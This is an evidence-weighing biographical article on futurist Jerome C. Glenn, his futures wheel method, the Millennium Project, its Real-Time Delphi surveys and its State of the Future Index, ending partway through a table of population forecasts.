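# Jerome C. Glenn: Futurist and Co-founder of the Millennium Project

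## Who is Jerome Glenn, and how did he become a futurist?

Jerome Clayton Glenn (born 9 August 1945) is an American futurist, someone who studies how the future could unfold and what people might do about it. He is best known for the futures wheel, a diagram for working out the consequences of a change, which he devised as a graduate student in the early 1970s, and for the Millennium Project, an international futures research organisation that he co-founded in 1996 and still runs.

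Futures research, also called futures studies or foresight, is the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures. Most practitioners lay out several outcomes, rather than trying to predict one, and ask which choices lead towards the better ones. One common tool is the scenario, a structured account of one way the future could unfold. Scenarios are usually written in sets so that a planner can see whether a decision would work in more than one of them. The Futurist's *The Search for Foresight* (2007) credits the technique to Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who later became one of Glenn's mentors.

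Another tool is the Delphi, a survey in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Suppose the question is when half of all new cars will be electric. Each expert gives a year, the organisers send back the spread of answers with the arguments for the early and late ones, and everyone answers again. Anonymity keeps junior members from deferring to famous ones, but the panel can still agree on a bad forecast.

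Most details of Glenn's early career come from profiles published by his own organisation, or by bodies that he belongs to or that have honoured him. The profiles are largely consistent about his degrees and jobs. Several also credit him with contributing to a nuclear arms treaty, the naming of a space shuttle and the spread of data networks to 29 countries, but those claims need outside evidence. Andersson treats him as a witness to the field's history, listing him among the people interviewed for *Future of the World*, a scholarly history of futures research.

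### Malawi, Antioch and Massachusetts

Glenn earned a bachelor's degree in philosophy at American University in Washington, D.C., in 1968. Lifeboat Foundation's *Jerome C. Glenn*, the fullest dated account of his career, adds that he wrestled for the university and led its international affairs organisation. The foundation, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, gave him an award in 2022. Glenn later competed internationally as a boomerang stuntman, and in one act the returning boomerang knocked a papier-mâché apple off his head.

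From 1968 to 1970, Glenn served in Malawi with the US Peace Corps. EventPrep's *Jerome Glenn*, a speaker profile, describes him as a health volunteer working on tuberculosis and leprosy. Both diseases need long treatment, so a clinic has to keep track of its patients as well as diagnose them, and his biographies give management as much weight as medicine. An earlier version of The Millennium Project's *Jerome C. Glenn* refers to a "national Leprosy system" but does not explain what it consisted of or how much of it was his work.

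He then turned to teaching. In 1971 he completed a master's degree in teaching social science, specializing in futures, at the Antioch-Putney Graduate School of Education, now part of Antioch University New England. There he wanted to bring the future into every subject. Under this approach, a biology or history teacher would ask where the subject was heading as part of an ordinary lesson. An author's note in *Space Trek*, a book he co-wrote later in the decade, contrasts this with "simply teaching futures 'courses'". According to the note, he created and directed a Consortium for the Futures in Education to promote his approach.

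Glenn then studied for a doctorate in futures research at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 1971–72, and he also taught the subject there. His biographies list him as "ABD" (all but dissertation), meaning he met the other requirements but never completed the dissertation.

### The Committee for the Future

In 1973 Glenn joined the Committee for the Future in Washington, which Barbara Marx Hubbard had founded in 1970 with the support of retired military officers, former NASA employees and industrialists. Its first large scheme had been Project Harvest Moon, a private expedition to fly two astronauts to the Moon on a leftover Apollo rocket and pay for it by selling lunar rock to the public. NASA reported in July 1972 that it had no serviceable lunar module to spare, and the committee dropped the plan.

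It had more success with meetings. A SYNCON, short for "synergistic convergence", was a conference designed to get people with opposed interests to plan together. Hubbard described the procedure in *An Interview with Barbara Marx Hubbard* (Volckmann, 2009). Her team built a large wheel-shaped enclosure, divided by walls into sectors such as health, education and economics. Participants joined a sector in groups that deliberately included people they disagreed with, and stated their goals, their needs and the resources they could offer. Then the organisers took the walls down, and the groups looked for shared goals and tried to match one group's needs with another's resources. Hubbard's partner John Whiteside, a former Air Force officer, produced a mock television newscast that reported what participants had agreed on.

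Hubbard and John Zwerver, a workshop coordinator quoted in SourceWatch's *Syncon*, both counted 25 of these events. Zwerver's list includes events on university campuses and in rural Jamaica, and a meeting of gang leaders and civic officials in Los Angeles. Glenn was SYNCON coordinator from 1973 to 1975. He did not invent the format, since a Los Angeles radio station had broadcast Hubbard and Hessenstamm's *Syncon and the future of man* (1972), an interview about a SYNCON in that city, before he arrived. Hubbard confirmed his role, telling Volckmann that "Jerry Glenn" organised the meetings. She was less reliable about his later career, since she went on to call him head of the United Nations University, a post he never held.

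It is harder to say whether the meetings changed anything. When Volckmann asked Hubbard if they had led to any specific action, she called the effect "intangible" and pointed to the later careers of people who had helped run them. A journalist's account from the period, reprinted online as *1976* (2009), is less enthusiastic. In it, Whiteside admitted that after six years of trying to get new options for the future out to the public, "we still don't really know how to do that." The committee had planned to replay participants' comments on video at a Washington futurists' convention, but the equipment failed.

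According to the same account, people kept trying because Kahn was the one futurist whom newspapers and congressional committees reliably called, and younger colleagues resented it. Dick Maynard, who led the Washington chapter of the World Future Society, the field's membership body, complained that few people got to question Kahn and argued for "wider participation and chances for feedback." SYNCON was one attempt to provide that. In the Association of Professional Futurists' *Jerome Glenn*, Glenn says he worked with and learned from both Hubbard and Kahn, as well as the forecaster Theodore Gordon.

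Glenn's biographies say that he coined the word "futuring" in 1973, but they cite no first printed use, so the claim rests on his word alone. He was still explaining the word's origin in a podcast interview described in The Millennium Project's *Jerome Glenn on The Futurepreneur Podcast* (2026).

The other is that the magazine *Saturday Review* singled him out in December 1974 as one of America's "unusually gifted young leaders", according to the author's note in *Space Trek*. That note was printed within about four years of the event, which makes it better evidence than a recent profile, though authors usually supply such notes themselves. The later Millennium Project biography makes the honour slightly grander, dropping "young" and placing him among the "most unusually gifted leaders of America". The December 1974 issues could settle the wording. So far, the evidence for this listing, too,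 comes only from Glenn and sources connected to him.

### Future Options Room, the Enterprise and SALT II

In 1975 Glenn, Roy Mason and Scott Dankman Joy founded Future Options Room, a consulting firm in Washington. Lifeboat Foundation calls the firm one of the first futures consultancies and says its board included Kahn, Gordon and Alvin Toffler, the author of the bestseller *Future Shock*. "One of the first" is a loose description, since Gordon already had his own consultancy, the Futures Group. Glenn also worked with the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn had founded. His Club of Rome member profile, *Glenn, Jerome*, lists the institute between the Committee for the Future and Future Options Room but gives no dates or job title.

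He published two books in this period. He wrote *Space Trek: The Endless Migration* (1978), about human expansion into space, with George S. Robinson, a Smithsonian Institution lawyer who specialised in space law. *Linking the Future* (1979) is about the experimental communities of Findhorn in Scotland, Auroville in India and Arcosanti in Arizona. *Future Mind* followed in 1989.

Glenn's best-supported major claim, which appears in his biographies, is that he was "instrumental" in naming the first space shuttle Enterprise. NASA had intended to call it Constitution, until fans of the TV series Star Trek mounted a write-in campaign for the name of the show's starship. Google Arts & Culture displays a document that it presents as the outline of a briefing Glenn gave to senior members of President Gerald Ford's staff on how numerous and influential those fans were. The caption repeats the word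 "instrumental".

The White House papers on the decision, Connor and Gorog's *Naming the Space Shuttle* (1976), do not mention Glenn. On 3 September 1976 William Gorog, a presidential aide, recommended Enterprise to Ford. His first reason was that NASA had received hundreds of thousands of letters from Star Trek fans, a group of millions with a deep interest in the space programme. He added that the name suited an economy built on enterprise and would give the unveiling some human interest. Among other staff, Jack Marsh preferred the name's naval history to "appealing to a T.V. fad", and Bob Hartmann thought the Navy should keep the name. Ford approved it by 8 September, and the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Talking Points for Space Shuttle Enterprise* (1976) mentions both the Navy and Star Trek.

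Gorog's main argument is the one Glenn's briefing is supposed to have made, so the briefing plausibly helped. But the letters made the same argument without him, and credit for the campaign is contested. Bjo Trimble, who led the letter-writing, said in File 770's *Bjo Comments on Final Flight of Enterprise* that several people now claimed to have done it all alone. "Contributed to" would be safer than "instrumental in".

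Much less evidence supports the treaty claim. SALT II was a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit long-range nuclear weapons, and Lifeboat Foundation credits Glenn with helping to write the part that barred the Soviet Union from deploying its fractional orbital bombardment system. An ordinary intercontinental missile climbs in a high arc, which radar can detect well before impact. A fractional orbital system instead puts its warhead into a low orbit, then fires a braking rocket to bring it down before it completes one circuit of the Earth. The low path shortens the radar warning, and the warhead can approach from any direction, including over the South Pole, out of view of radars that face north.

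The treaty does ban such weapons. Article IX, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, forbids systems for placing weapons of mass destruction in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". The ban applies to both countries, though the biography mentions only one, and covers development and testing as well as deployment. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, neither side ratified SALT II, so it never became binding law, although both honoured its terms until 1986.

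Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty, but its text does not name the drafters, so it can neither confirm nor refute that Glenn had a role. Other profiles repeat the claim, including the World Academy of Art and Science's *Jerome Glenn*, but none identifies whom he advised or what he wrote. His own account is the only evidence for his part in the ban.

### Development work and CARINET

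From 1981 to 1985 Glenn was deputy director of Partnership for Productivity International, an organisation that worked on economic development in poorer countries. His job centred on micro-enterprises, very small businesses that often consist of one person or a family. According to the earlier Millennium Project biography, he was involved in national strategic planning, institutional design, training and evaluation in Africa, the Middle East, Asia, the Caribbean and Latin America.

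In the early 1980s, people working across that many countries had to communicate by post, telex and very expensive international telephone calls. In 1983 Glenn created CARINET, a computer network through which people in developing countries could exchange messages. By his own account, he had sent his first email in 1973.

Packet switching made such a network affordable. At the time, an ordinary telephone call reserved an end-to-end circuit for its whole duration, and the caller paid for every minute, even when no one was speaking. Computer messaging wastes most of such a circuit. A fast typist produces about five characters a second, or roughly 50 bits, while even a slow modem of the time could carry 300 bits a second. Five-sixths of the line's capacity therefore goes unused during typing, and all of it goes unused while the user reads or thinks.

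A packet-switched network breaks each message into short blocks and labels each block with information about where it should go. Switching computers along the route pass the blocks on, sending those from many users over the same long-distance line, so the users share its cost. Someone in Nairobi, for example, could make a local call to the nearest entry point and pay mainly for the data sent, not for an international call. X.25, the standard that telephone authorities adopted in 1976, specified how a customer's equipment should connect to such a network. Networks built on it also checked blocks for errors and resent damaged ones, which helped on noisy lines.

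According to his Association of Professional Futurists profile, Glenn was "instrumental" in getting X.25 packet switching into 29 developing countries in the mid-1980s, and this was "key to low-cost access to the Internet". His EventPrep and World Academy of Art and Science profiles use almost the same words, so they do not count as separate confirmation. None of the three lists the 29 countries. In most countries at that time, the national telecommunications authority decided whether to install a packet network, so Glenn's part would have been to persuade officials, advise them or bring them customers. He may well have done this, but the only source is his own account.

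The internet uses different rules from X.25. An X.25 network could carry internet traffic and gave engineers and users practice with data communication, but a country that had one still needed an internet connection.

CARINET's existence and fate are better documented. It was later acquired by CGNET Services International, a company founded in Palo Alto, California. The earlier Millennium Project biography calls the buyer "CGIARnet", apparently confusing the company with its first client, the CGIAR, a consortium of agricultural research centres for developing countries. CGNET's own history, *IT without borders*, also dates the company's beginnings to 1983, when a pilot project linked seven CGIAR offices by computer messaging. Glenn was therefore an early builder of such networks, but he had at least one direct contemporary. The sale suggests that CARINET had users or connections worth paying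 for, but it does not establish the biography's claim that CARINET was "the leading computer network in the developing world".

### The American Council for the United Nations University

From 1988 to 2007 Glenn ran the American Council for the United Nations University as its executive director. The university, based in Tokyo, is a research and teaching body that studies problems of concern to the UN. According to The Millennium Project's *Jerome C. Glenn*, his current official biography, he represented the university to Americans and American interests to the university. The Club of Rome profile gives the same dates and calls him the university's representative in Washington. He had been in the job for eight years when he co-founded the Millennium Project.

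## What is the futures wheel, and how useful is it?

To make a futures wheel, a group writes a trend or event in the middle of a sheet of paper and, in a ring around it, the direct, or first-order, consequences they expect. A second ring holds the consequences of those consequences, and a third ring usually follows. The group needs only a pen and paper.

### Origin and spread

Sources differ by a year on when Glenn invented the futures wheel. Two popular guides, Clearer Thinking (2015) and Mind Tools' *The Futures Wheel*, give 1972. Glenn (2021) writes in *The Futures Wheel* that he invented it in 1971, while he was a student at Antioch, and first published it in spring 1972. The guides probably mistook the publication date for the date of invention. Clearer Thinking reproduces a wheel from the 1972 article, "Futurizing Teaching vs Futures Course", in the journal *Social Science Record*.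 The 1971 date depends on Glenn's word, but it is consistent with spring publication, since he must have had the idea some time before the issue went to press.

The wheel began as a teaching aid, as the article's title suggests. In *The Futures Wheel*, an independent guide, Bengston (2015), a social scientist at the US Forest Service, says its original purpose was to help students understand the implications of change. Glenn says it spread through workshops on futures teaching that the University of Massachusetts School of Education ran in the early 1970s, and then through consultants.

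Two dissertations from that school support parts of this account. *The Development of a Teachers' Guide to Future-Oriented Education* (Kauffman, 1974) describes a futures programme that could not keep up with demand. The programme had received more than 1,000 requests for information in 18 months, and in 1974 it ran a course for teachers in the Nantucket schools. *A survey of pre-high school future studies programs* (Guy, 1978) gives direct evidence of the wheel in use, with an appendix of pupils' work that includes futures wheels, collages and drawings. Guy was close to the method's origins, having earned a master's degree from Antioch-Putney in 1971, as Glenn did, but her appendix still shows that children below high-school age were drawing futures wheels within about six years of the first article.

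Businesses also adopted the futures wheel. Glenn cites a five-step planning sequence from the Diebold Corporation in 1980: scan the environment, identify the major forces, assess their impacts, develop strategies and monitor. The wheel was the tool for the third step.

### How to draw one

Glenn's worked example starts from the trend towards smaller and cheaper computer communication devices. The leader writes this in the middle, draws an oval around it and asks the group what necessarily goes with it. Each answer goes at the end of a short spoke. The example has six:

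- more people in communications
- more awareness of other new technologies
- shops selling the devices
- a faster and more complex daily life
- more awareness of other cultures and ideas
- more business transactions in less time

The leader then draws an oval around each of the six and tells the group to forget about the original trend. The group names what each of the six would lead to, and the leader adds two or three spokes to each oval. The second ring in the example includes high-tech training for sales staff, information overload, economic growth and more international trade. It also shows how rough a first draft can be, since "Life more complex" appears twice and the first ring already contains almost the same item.

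Bengston advises finishing each ring before starting the next. A group that follows one chain of consequences to its end before starting another tends to think linearly and produce weaker ideas. The rings also distinguish the wheel from a mind map, whose branches may not show which consequences are first-order and which are second-order.

The leader's question has become less strict over the years. Glenn originally asked for "necessary correlations", things that had to accompany the change. He notes that most users now ask for likely consequences. Bengston asks only what "might happen next", and welcomes remote possibilities. Read strictly, Glenn's original question would allow very few items, while Bengston's would allow almost anything, so the lines on two groups' wheels can mean quite different things.

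Groups also have to decide what to do with doubtful suggestions. In the quick approach, people call out consequences with little or no criticism, and the group edits the wheel for realism afterwards. Peter Wagschal, a futures educator at Massachusetts who supervised Guy's dissertation, preferred a slower approach. Under his "rule of unanimity", an item goes on the wheel only if everyone finds it plausible. He argued that without such a restriction, groups soon reach conclusions "so speculative as to be of little worth".

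However, Toivonen (2021), in *Advancing futures thinking in the real estate field*, points out that people may not recognise a possible consequence outside their own expertise, so requiring unanimity can exclude the early signs that a specialist was there to supply. If the aim is to find surprises, listing consequences first and editing later seems better. Wagschal's rule makes more sense when the group has to produce a short list that all its members will defend.

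### Later versions

Glenn became dissatisfied with the original because it did not make people consider a wide enough range of consequences. A group of economists would naturally list economic effects and give less thought to cultural or environmental ones. His Version 2 requires the group to consider consequences in domains chosen beforehand. For a wheel on African economic integration, he suggests political, cultural, environmental, psychological, technological, educational, public welfare and economic domains. This version makes economists consider culture but does not give them expertise in it. Trainers have used it since the late 1970s, though far less than the original, and it first appeared in print in 1993.

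Version 3 adds historical forces and present-day correlations to the future consequences, in a cone-like shape. In a discussion of any trend, some people want to talk about how it arose and others about what is happening now, but the original wheel covers only what comes next. Three teams can each take one part and then combine their results. Martin Potůček of Charles University in Prague led the first application, on European integration. The diagram is hard to draw on flat paper, and Glenn suggests software that can rotate it or hide detail until the user asks for it.

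Glenn also proposed building a wheel through an online Delphi, so that an international panel could contribute without meeting. It would have five rounds:

1. Panellists rate a list of trends or events and suggest others.
2. They see the responses, then refine and rank the list.
3. They name first-order consequences of the top-ranked items.
4. The organisers display these as a ring, and panellists add second-order consequences.
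5. The organisers display both rings.

The size of each oval would show how many panellists had named that consequence, which an ordinary wheel does not record. But frequency is a poor guide to likelihood, because more people will think of an obvious consequence than an obscure one, however likely each is. The outline also has no round for panellists to revise the consequences after seeing them, although revision is one of the main reasons for running a Delphi.

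### Limits

Glenn is fairly open about the method's weaknesses. The most basic is that a line on the wheel looks like a causal link, so a group may mistake correlation for causation. For instance, someone might draw a line from more business transactions to economic growth, when growth could equally cause the transactions, or low interest rates could cause both.

The rings can also mislead people about time. Each ring marks one step in a chain of consequences, however long that step takes. A first-order consequence may take decades to arrive, while a third-order one may follow within weeks of the second-order one that leads to it. A participant in Toivonen's workshops remarked that items on the same ring look as though they will happen together.

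A more serious problem is that the wheel uses the same kind of oval for likely and unlikely consequences. Suppose a city bans private cars from its centre. More people take the bus, so the council spends more on buses, and to pay for them it cuts library hours. If each step is 70% likely given the one before, the chance of the whole chain is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, though the library cuts could still happen for some other reason.

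The number of items also grows quickly. If the same invented wheel has six first-order consequences and three branches at each later step, it has 18 second-order and 54 third-order consequences, 78 in all. Bengston reports a larger, real wheel on the trend for forests in the northern United States to grow uniformly old. It has 5 first-order consequences, 26 second-order and 122 third-order. The outermost ones include more political influence over forest management and a decline in wildlife tourism as habitats change. Bengston argues that such distant consequences may be the most important, because most analyses stop at the obvious ones. They are also the least reliable, because they depend on the longest chains of uncertain steps.

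Several methods are meant to restore the missing information. Glenn recommends the Futures Polygon, a related technique that shows the relationships among consequences in more detail, to partly address the problems of timing and probability. A simpler method is to have participants score each consequence. In the futurist Joel Barker's Implications Wheel, they score likelihood and desirability, so planners can pick out, for example, very undesirable consequences that the group thinks likely. *Using the Implications Wheel in Horizon Scanning*, by Bengston, DeVaney and colleagues, applied the method to growing public apathy towards the environment, and even a quick, small exercise produced 155 implications. The scores help planners sort the implications, but they are still the participants' guesses.

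A wheel can also contain contradictory consequences. The futurist David Snyder drew one for the US National Security Agency about its growing dependence on software, and its second-order consequences included both "more control" and "less control". Glenn sees this as a possible strength. The two items came from different first-order consequences, and together they raised a real question about how managers would respond. His defence is fair as long as somebody follows up the question, since the wheel provides no way to answer it.

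The results depend above all on who takes part. Glenn writes that the wheel is no better than the collective judgement of its users, and says the same of the Delphi and of SYNCON, the conference format he coordinated in the 1970s. To address this, Bengston recommends choosing people who think differently and, for important questions, running several groups of four to six.

### Does it improve foresight?

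The wheel is popular. *The Future Ripples Method* (Epp et al., 2022) describes it as widely used in foresight and builds a half-day workshop for innovation teams around it. *Applied Futurism*, an introduction to the field for actuaries, gives it a section of its own. Snyder told Glenn that when a planning exercise gets stuck, he does a wheel with the group and "everything starts flowing again". These examples show that people find the method convenient and stimulating, but they are much weaker evidence that it gives people a better picture of the future.

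In *Future Mind* (1989), Glenn imagined a video recorder that behaved as if it were conscious, and used a futures wheel to work out what features it would need. They included voice commands, electronic payment and a program that tracked the owner's viewing habits and made recommendations, all of which viewers now take for granted. But this is a single example, chosen by the method's inventor, and judging his accuracy would also require looking at the wheels that turned out wrong.

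Researchers have evaluated the method at least twice. Benckendorff (2008), a tourism researcher in Australia, tested it with three groups of 8 to 11 students and academics. Participants first rated 62 trends that could affect tourism over the next 20 years, and each group then explored the 10 to 12 it considered most important and least certain. The groups produced 559 items in total, and none went beyond five levels of consequences. They had about 100 minutes for the wheels, or roughly nine minutes a trend, and Benckendorff recommended limiting future sessions to five or six trends. The rings keep a wheel from becoming what Glenn calls "intellectual spaghetti", but Benckendorff found that reminding people to keep to them interrupted the discussion.

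Benckendorff concluded that the wheel was useful and compared well with other forecasting techniques, including the Delphi. His study cannot support the comparison, because no group used another technique on the same trends. The 559 items show that the method generates a lot of material quickly, but not how much of it was right. He did not check them against later events, and could hardly have done so that soon after the sessions.

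Toivonen's study was larger but measured participants' opinions. Between 2017 and 2019, 70 master's students and 44 property professionals in Finland drew wheels on subjects such as Airbnb and shrinking cities, then answered open questions about the experience. None had used the method before. Most of their comments were favourable, and both groups said they expected to use it again. The students worried that the results depended too much on who took part, while the professionals found it hard to decide which consequences belonged on the wheel. These findings are useful to a teacher choosing a classroom exercise, but people who have just spent two or three hours on an enjoyable group task are likely to speak well of it. Toivonen had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have liked an ordinary discussion as much.

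A web search turns up no controlled test of the futures wheel, though one may exist in the specialist literature. The gap extends beyond Glenn's method. Derbyshire (2022), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, describes a "pressing need" for evidence that the field's tools work. A basic test would not be difficult to design. Researchers could randomly assign people to draw a wheel or simply list consequences, give both groups the same time and information, and have judges rate the results without knowing which method each group had used. To measure foresight as well as creativity, they would then have to wait a few years and count how many of the consequences had come true.

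## How was the Millennium Project founded, and how does it work?

Glenn founded the Millennium Project with Theodore Gordon, the forecaster he had worked with in the 1970s. It consists of a coordinating office in Washington and a network of local groups, called Nodes, which find experts for its surveys and do their own research.

Gordon supplied much of the Project's method. In 1964 he and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published the first Delphi study, and he later devised the Project's online Delphi and its index of global prospects. He had also been chief engineer on the Saturn S-IV rocket stage, according to the notices The Millennium Project published when he died in February 2024. Elizabeth Florescu, now a board member, has supported the work and handles enquiries about the index.

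### From feasibility study to independence

The two founders spent several years finding out whether such an organisation could work. A preliminary study took place in 1991 under the American Council for the United Nations University, which Glenn then directed. A longer feasibility study followed from 1992 to 1995, and The Millennium Project divides it into three phases:

1. In 1992–93, with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the founders identified futurists around the world, drafted a design and tested it on questions about population and the environment.
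2. In 1993–94 the United Nations Development Programme paid for papers on futures research methods and on long-range issues in Africa.
3. In 1994–95 UNESCO funded the final stage, which ended with a report from the United Nations University's development economics institute in Helsinki.

More than 200 futurists and scholars from about 50 countries took part. The university, the Smithsonian Institution, and Gordon's consultancy (the Futures Group) were partners.

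Gordon (2016), in *The Delphi Method*, reports that in a small test during the first phase, the organisers sent out 76 questionnaires by airmail, fax and email and got 42 back. Only 25 of those 42 people answered the second round, about a third of those originally invited.

The Project formally began in February 1996 as part of the American Council. According to The Millennium Project's timeline of its Washington office, the Project moved to the World Federation of United Nations Associations in 2007 and became an independent nonprofit in 2009. It has worked with UN bodies throughout but is not a UN body itself.

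People often confuse Glenn's Millennium Project with the UN Millennium Project, which Secretary-General Kofi Annan commissioned in 2002. The economist Jeffrey Sachs led the UN project, whose task was to work out how countries could meet the Millennium Development Goals, a set of targets on poverty, health and education for 2015. For example, a library catalogue record for Glenn and Gordon's *Futures research methodology* (2009) mistakenly lists "UN Millennium Project" as an author.

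### Nodes

A group becomes a Node by signing an agreement with the Washington office. Under The Millennium Project's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2017), the Node takes responsibility for a region or subject, chooses its own chair and looks for its own funding. It also sets up a planning committee to review its research, ideally with members from government, business, universities and voluntary organisations. Its work must be apolitical. An older version of the *Memorandum of Understanding* let the Washington office keep about 10% of any grant that a Node won for its own work.

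Glenn, in *The AC-UNU Millennium Project*, a talk from 2000, described how a question travels through the network. Together with the older agreement, his account gives these steps:

1. The Washington office writes a questionnaire, for example on which developments could most change the future, and sends it to the Nodes.
2. Each Node chooses knowledgeable people in its area, translates the questions if necessary and returns the answers in English.
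3. The Washington office combines the answers, including views on what should be done and who should do it.
4. The Nodes take the results to policymakers responsible for the subject and interview them. The interview doubles as a briefing on what the panel thinks.
5. The Washington office puts everything together in a report and sends it back to the participants.

Nodes also run their own projects. In The Millennium Project's *MP Nodes Initiatives* (2025), the Bulgarian Node lists work on UNESCO's ethical framework for AI, and a Brazilian Node wants to develop and test AI-powered foresight methods with other Nodes.

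Glenn counted 11 Nodes in the network in his 2000 talk. His *The Millennium Project and its Global Futures Intelligence System* gives 49 as of October 2013, and a Millennium Project press release gave 56 in November 2015. *State of the future V19 and the global futures system* (Calof and Smith, 2018) puts the number at 63.

Recent figures are less clear. In a press release of 15 August 2026, The Millennium Project (2026) claimed "over 70 Nodes", but the list in its margin has 62, or 65 with the three regional networks. The Millennium Project's *Global Network of Futures Research Nodes* gives 72, but its regional figures add up to 64. The higher totals most likely include inactive groups, since The Millennium Project's network map has separate symbols for Nodes that are "dormant" or "in transition". If so, the network has grown little since 2018.

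### Real-Time Delphi

A conventional Delphi is slow. Gordon estimated that each round takes about three weeks, and a study with three rounds takes three to four months. Gordon and Pease, in *RT Delphi*, proposed a way to do without rounds. Suppose the question is what share of the world's electricity will come from renewable sources in 2040. A Real-Time Delphi would work like this:

1. A participant opens the online questionnaire, enters 70% and gives a reason.
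2. The software adds the answer to the others, recalculates the group's average or median, and displays it with everyone's reasons but no names.
3. The participant sees that the group's figure is 50%, reads an argument about the cost of new power lines, and either changes the answer or leaves it.
4. On a later visit, the participant finds the original answer beside the latest group results and can revise it again.
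5. When the survey closes, the organisers report the spread of answers and the reasons for the highest and lowest ones.

An early trial of the roundless Delphi method was a Project study of developments that could affect the world's energy supply. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a "Roundless" approach to running a Delphi study*, found that the method produced information as rich as the slower method. However, he was evaluating his own invention, and rich information is not necessarily accurate.

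Doing away with rounds also has the drawback that people no longer reconsider their answers in light of the same results, as they do in a conventional Delphi. Steiner points out in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* that the results people see in a real-time version depend on when they take part. Someone who answers fourth sees the views of only three others, which may be unusual, and may never come back to see the rest. Steiner's software can hide the group results until a set number of people have answered. The Project could do the same, but it would lose some of the speed.

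### *State of the Future* and the methods handbook

The Project's best-known publication is *State of the Future*, a recurring report that had reached twenty editions by 2024. Its framework is a list of 15 Global Challenges: sustainable development and climate change, clean water, population and resources, democratization, foresight and decision-making, the global convergence of information technology, the gap between rich and poor, health, education, peace and conflict, the status of women, transnational organized crime, energy, science and technology, and global ethics. For each challenge, the Project describes the current situation, a desirable one, and policies that could achieve it.

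The list is so broad that it is hard to think of a public problem outside it. This makes it convenient for sorting news and research, but it does little to help a government with a limited budget decide which challenge to tackle first.

Calof and Smith, who work on foresight at the University of Ottawa, reviewed the nineteenth edition and recommended it to researchers and decision-makers. They praised its breadth and its mixture of surveys, interviews, workshops and scenarios. Their main reservation was that the amount of material could intimidate newcomers. As evidence of the report's impact, they cited endorsements, including one from Ban Ki-moon, the former UN Secretary-General, but endorsements don't show that the people who gave them changed any decision because of the report. The review also did not compare earlier editions with later events.

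*Futures Research Methodology*, the Project's handbook, grew out of the papers from the feasibility study. It had 18 chapters in 2000, about half of them by people who had invented a method or done much to develop it. Version 3.0, published in 2009, covers 37 methods in about 1,300 pages. As of February 2026, the Project was planning an update that would consider what AI means for each method and perhaps add about ten more methods.

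The Project estimates that about 1,000 universities use its materials, but does not explain how it arrived at the figure. There is some outside evidence of use. In 2000, Mills and Bishop acknowledged that much of *Applied Futurism*, their study note for the Society of Actuaries, came from the feasibility study's papers, so trainee actuaries were learning from this material within a few years of its publication.

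### The State of the Future Index

The State of the Future Index (SOFI) combines many measures of human welfare, from literacy to carbon dioxide, into one number intended to show whether the outlook is improving. The Project chooses the variables with the help of expert panels, collects at least 20 years of data on each and extends the trends about ten years ahead.

The index scores each variable from 0, the worst plausible value, to 1, the best. Each score is multiplied by a weight for the variable's importance, and the results are added up. The index for any year is that year's total divided by the total for a reference year, so the reference year always scores 1.00.

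Gordon, Hughes and colleagues (2010), in *Producing state of the future indexes using the international futures model*, illustrate this with two variables for an imaginary country:

| Variable | Worst | Best | 2005 | 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 75 | 83 | 77 | 80 | 0.8 |
| GDP per person | 7,000 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 9,000 | 0.9 |

In 2005, life expectancy is 2 years above the worst value on a scale 8 years long, and GDP is halfway up its scale. The totals are:

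- 2005: (0.8 × 2/8) + (0.9 × 1,500/3,000) = 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.65
- 2020: (0.8 × 5/8) + (0.9 × 2,000/3,000) = 0.50 + 0.60 = 1.10

The index for 2020 is 1.10 ÷ 0.65, or 1.69. This looks like a 69% improvement, although life expectancy rose by only 4% and GDP by 6%. The choice of end points accounts for much of the difference. If the worst life expectancy were 65 instead of 75, the same data would give an index of about 1.29.

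The index also measures change from a country's own starting point, so a poor country can easily outscore a rich one. When Gordon and colleagues compared Brazil, Germany and Nigeria, Nigeria had by far the steepest rise because the model projected large gains from a low base. So they also publish the undivided total, which shows how close a country is to the best values.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. In the 2010 version, research and development spending has a weight of 8.63 and infant mortality 7.01. Someone who considered infant mortality more important would get a different index.

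The current global version of the index has 29 variables. The Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index* warns that the graph's "apparent precision" is not accuracy and that gains in one area can hide losses in another. For instance, more internet users could offset more wars. The index is more useful for testing which variables matter within the model. In one such test, the outlook to 2035 improved considerably when carbon dioxide fell as fast as it had previously risen.

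The nineteenth edition of *State of the Future* projected that the index would improve by 1.14% over the next decade, compared with 3.14% for 1990–2017. The newest version, which covers the COVID-19 pandemic, shows a worse outlook to 2030 than the previous one. The Project still finds the world improving in more areas than not. The separate results for each variable are easier to interpret than the combined number, because readers can decide how much each variable matters.

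### How far can the panels be trusted?

Glenn has never presented the panels as representative. In 2000 he said the Project was "not doing a general opinion poll" and wanted advanced thinking from across the political spectrum. Gordon wrote that a Delphi's results do not predict how a larger population, or even another panel, would answer. A percentage from one of these studies therefore describes only the people who replied.

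Choosing participants through Nodes brings in people whom a Washington office would not know, and lets them answer in their own language. But each chair's contacts also shape the panel, and Gordon warned that asking experts to recommend other experts can lead to cliques. The Nodes are also unevenly distributed. Europe has 26 of the 64 in the regional breakdown, while the August 2026 list has none for Nigeria, Indonesia or Bangladesh, which together have more than 600 million people.

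Research on Delphi's accuracy is mixed, and Gordon acknowledges the criticism in his chapter. Fred Woudenberg concluded in 1991 that Delphi was no more accurate than other methods, and that panels reach consensus because people with extreme opinions come under pressure to conform. Gene Rowe and George Wright were more favourable in a 2001 review. Among the studies they covered, Delphi outperformed ordinary discussion groups in five, tied in two and did worse in one. They found no clear reason to prefer other structured techniques, such as telling a group to argue both sides of a question, over Delphi. Gordon thought Delphi was probably no more accurate than any expert, and that its value lies in the ideas and reasons it collects.

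The Project does not seem to have published a systematic score of its past forecasts, but the Delphi from the feasibility study included population forecasts for 2018 that can now be checked. The table compares the panel's median with a simple projection that assumes each population kept growing for 25 years at the 1992 rate given in the study. The actual figures are rounded UN estimates, and all numbers are in millions.

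| Place | Panel's forecast | Constant growth | Actual, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 8,000 | 8,230 | 7,700 |
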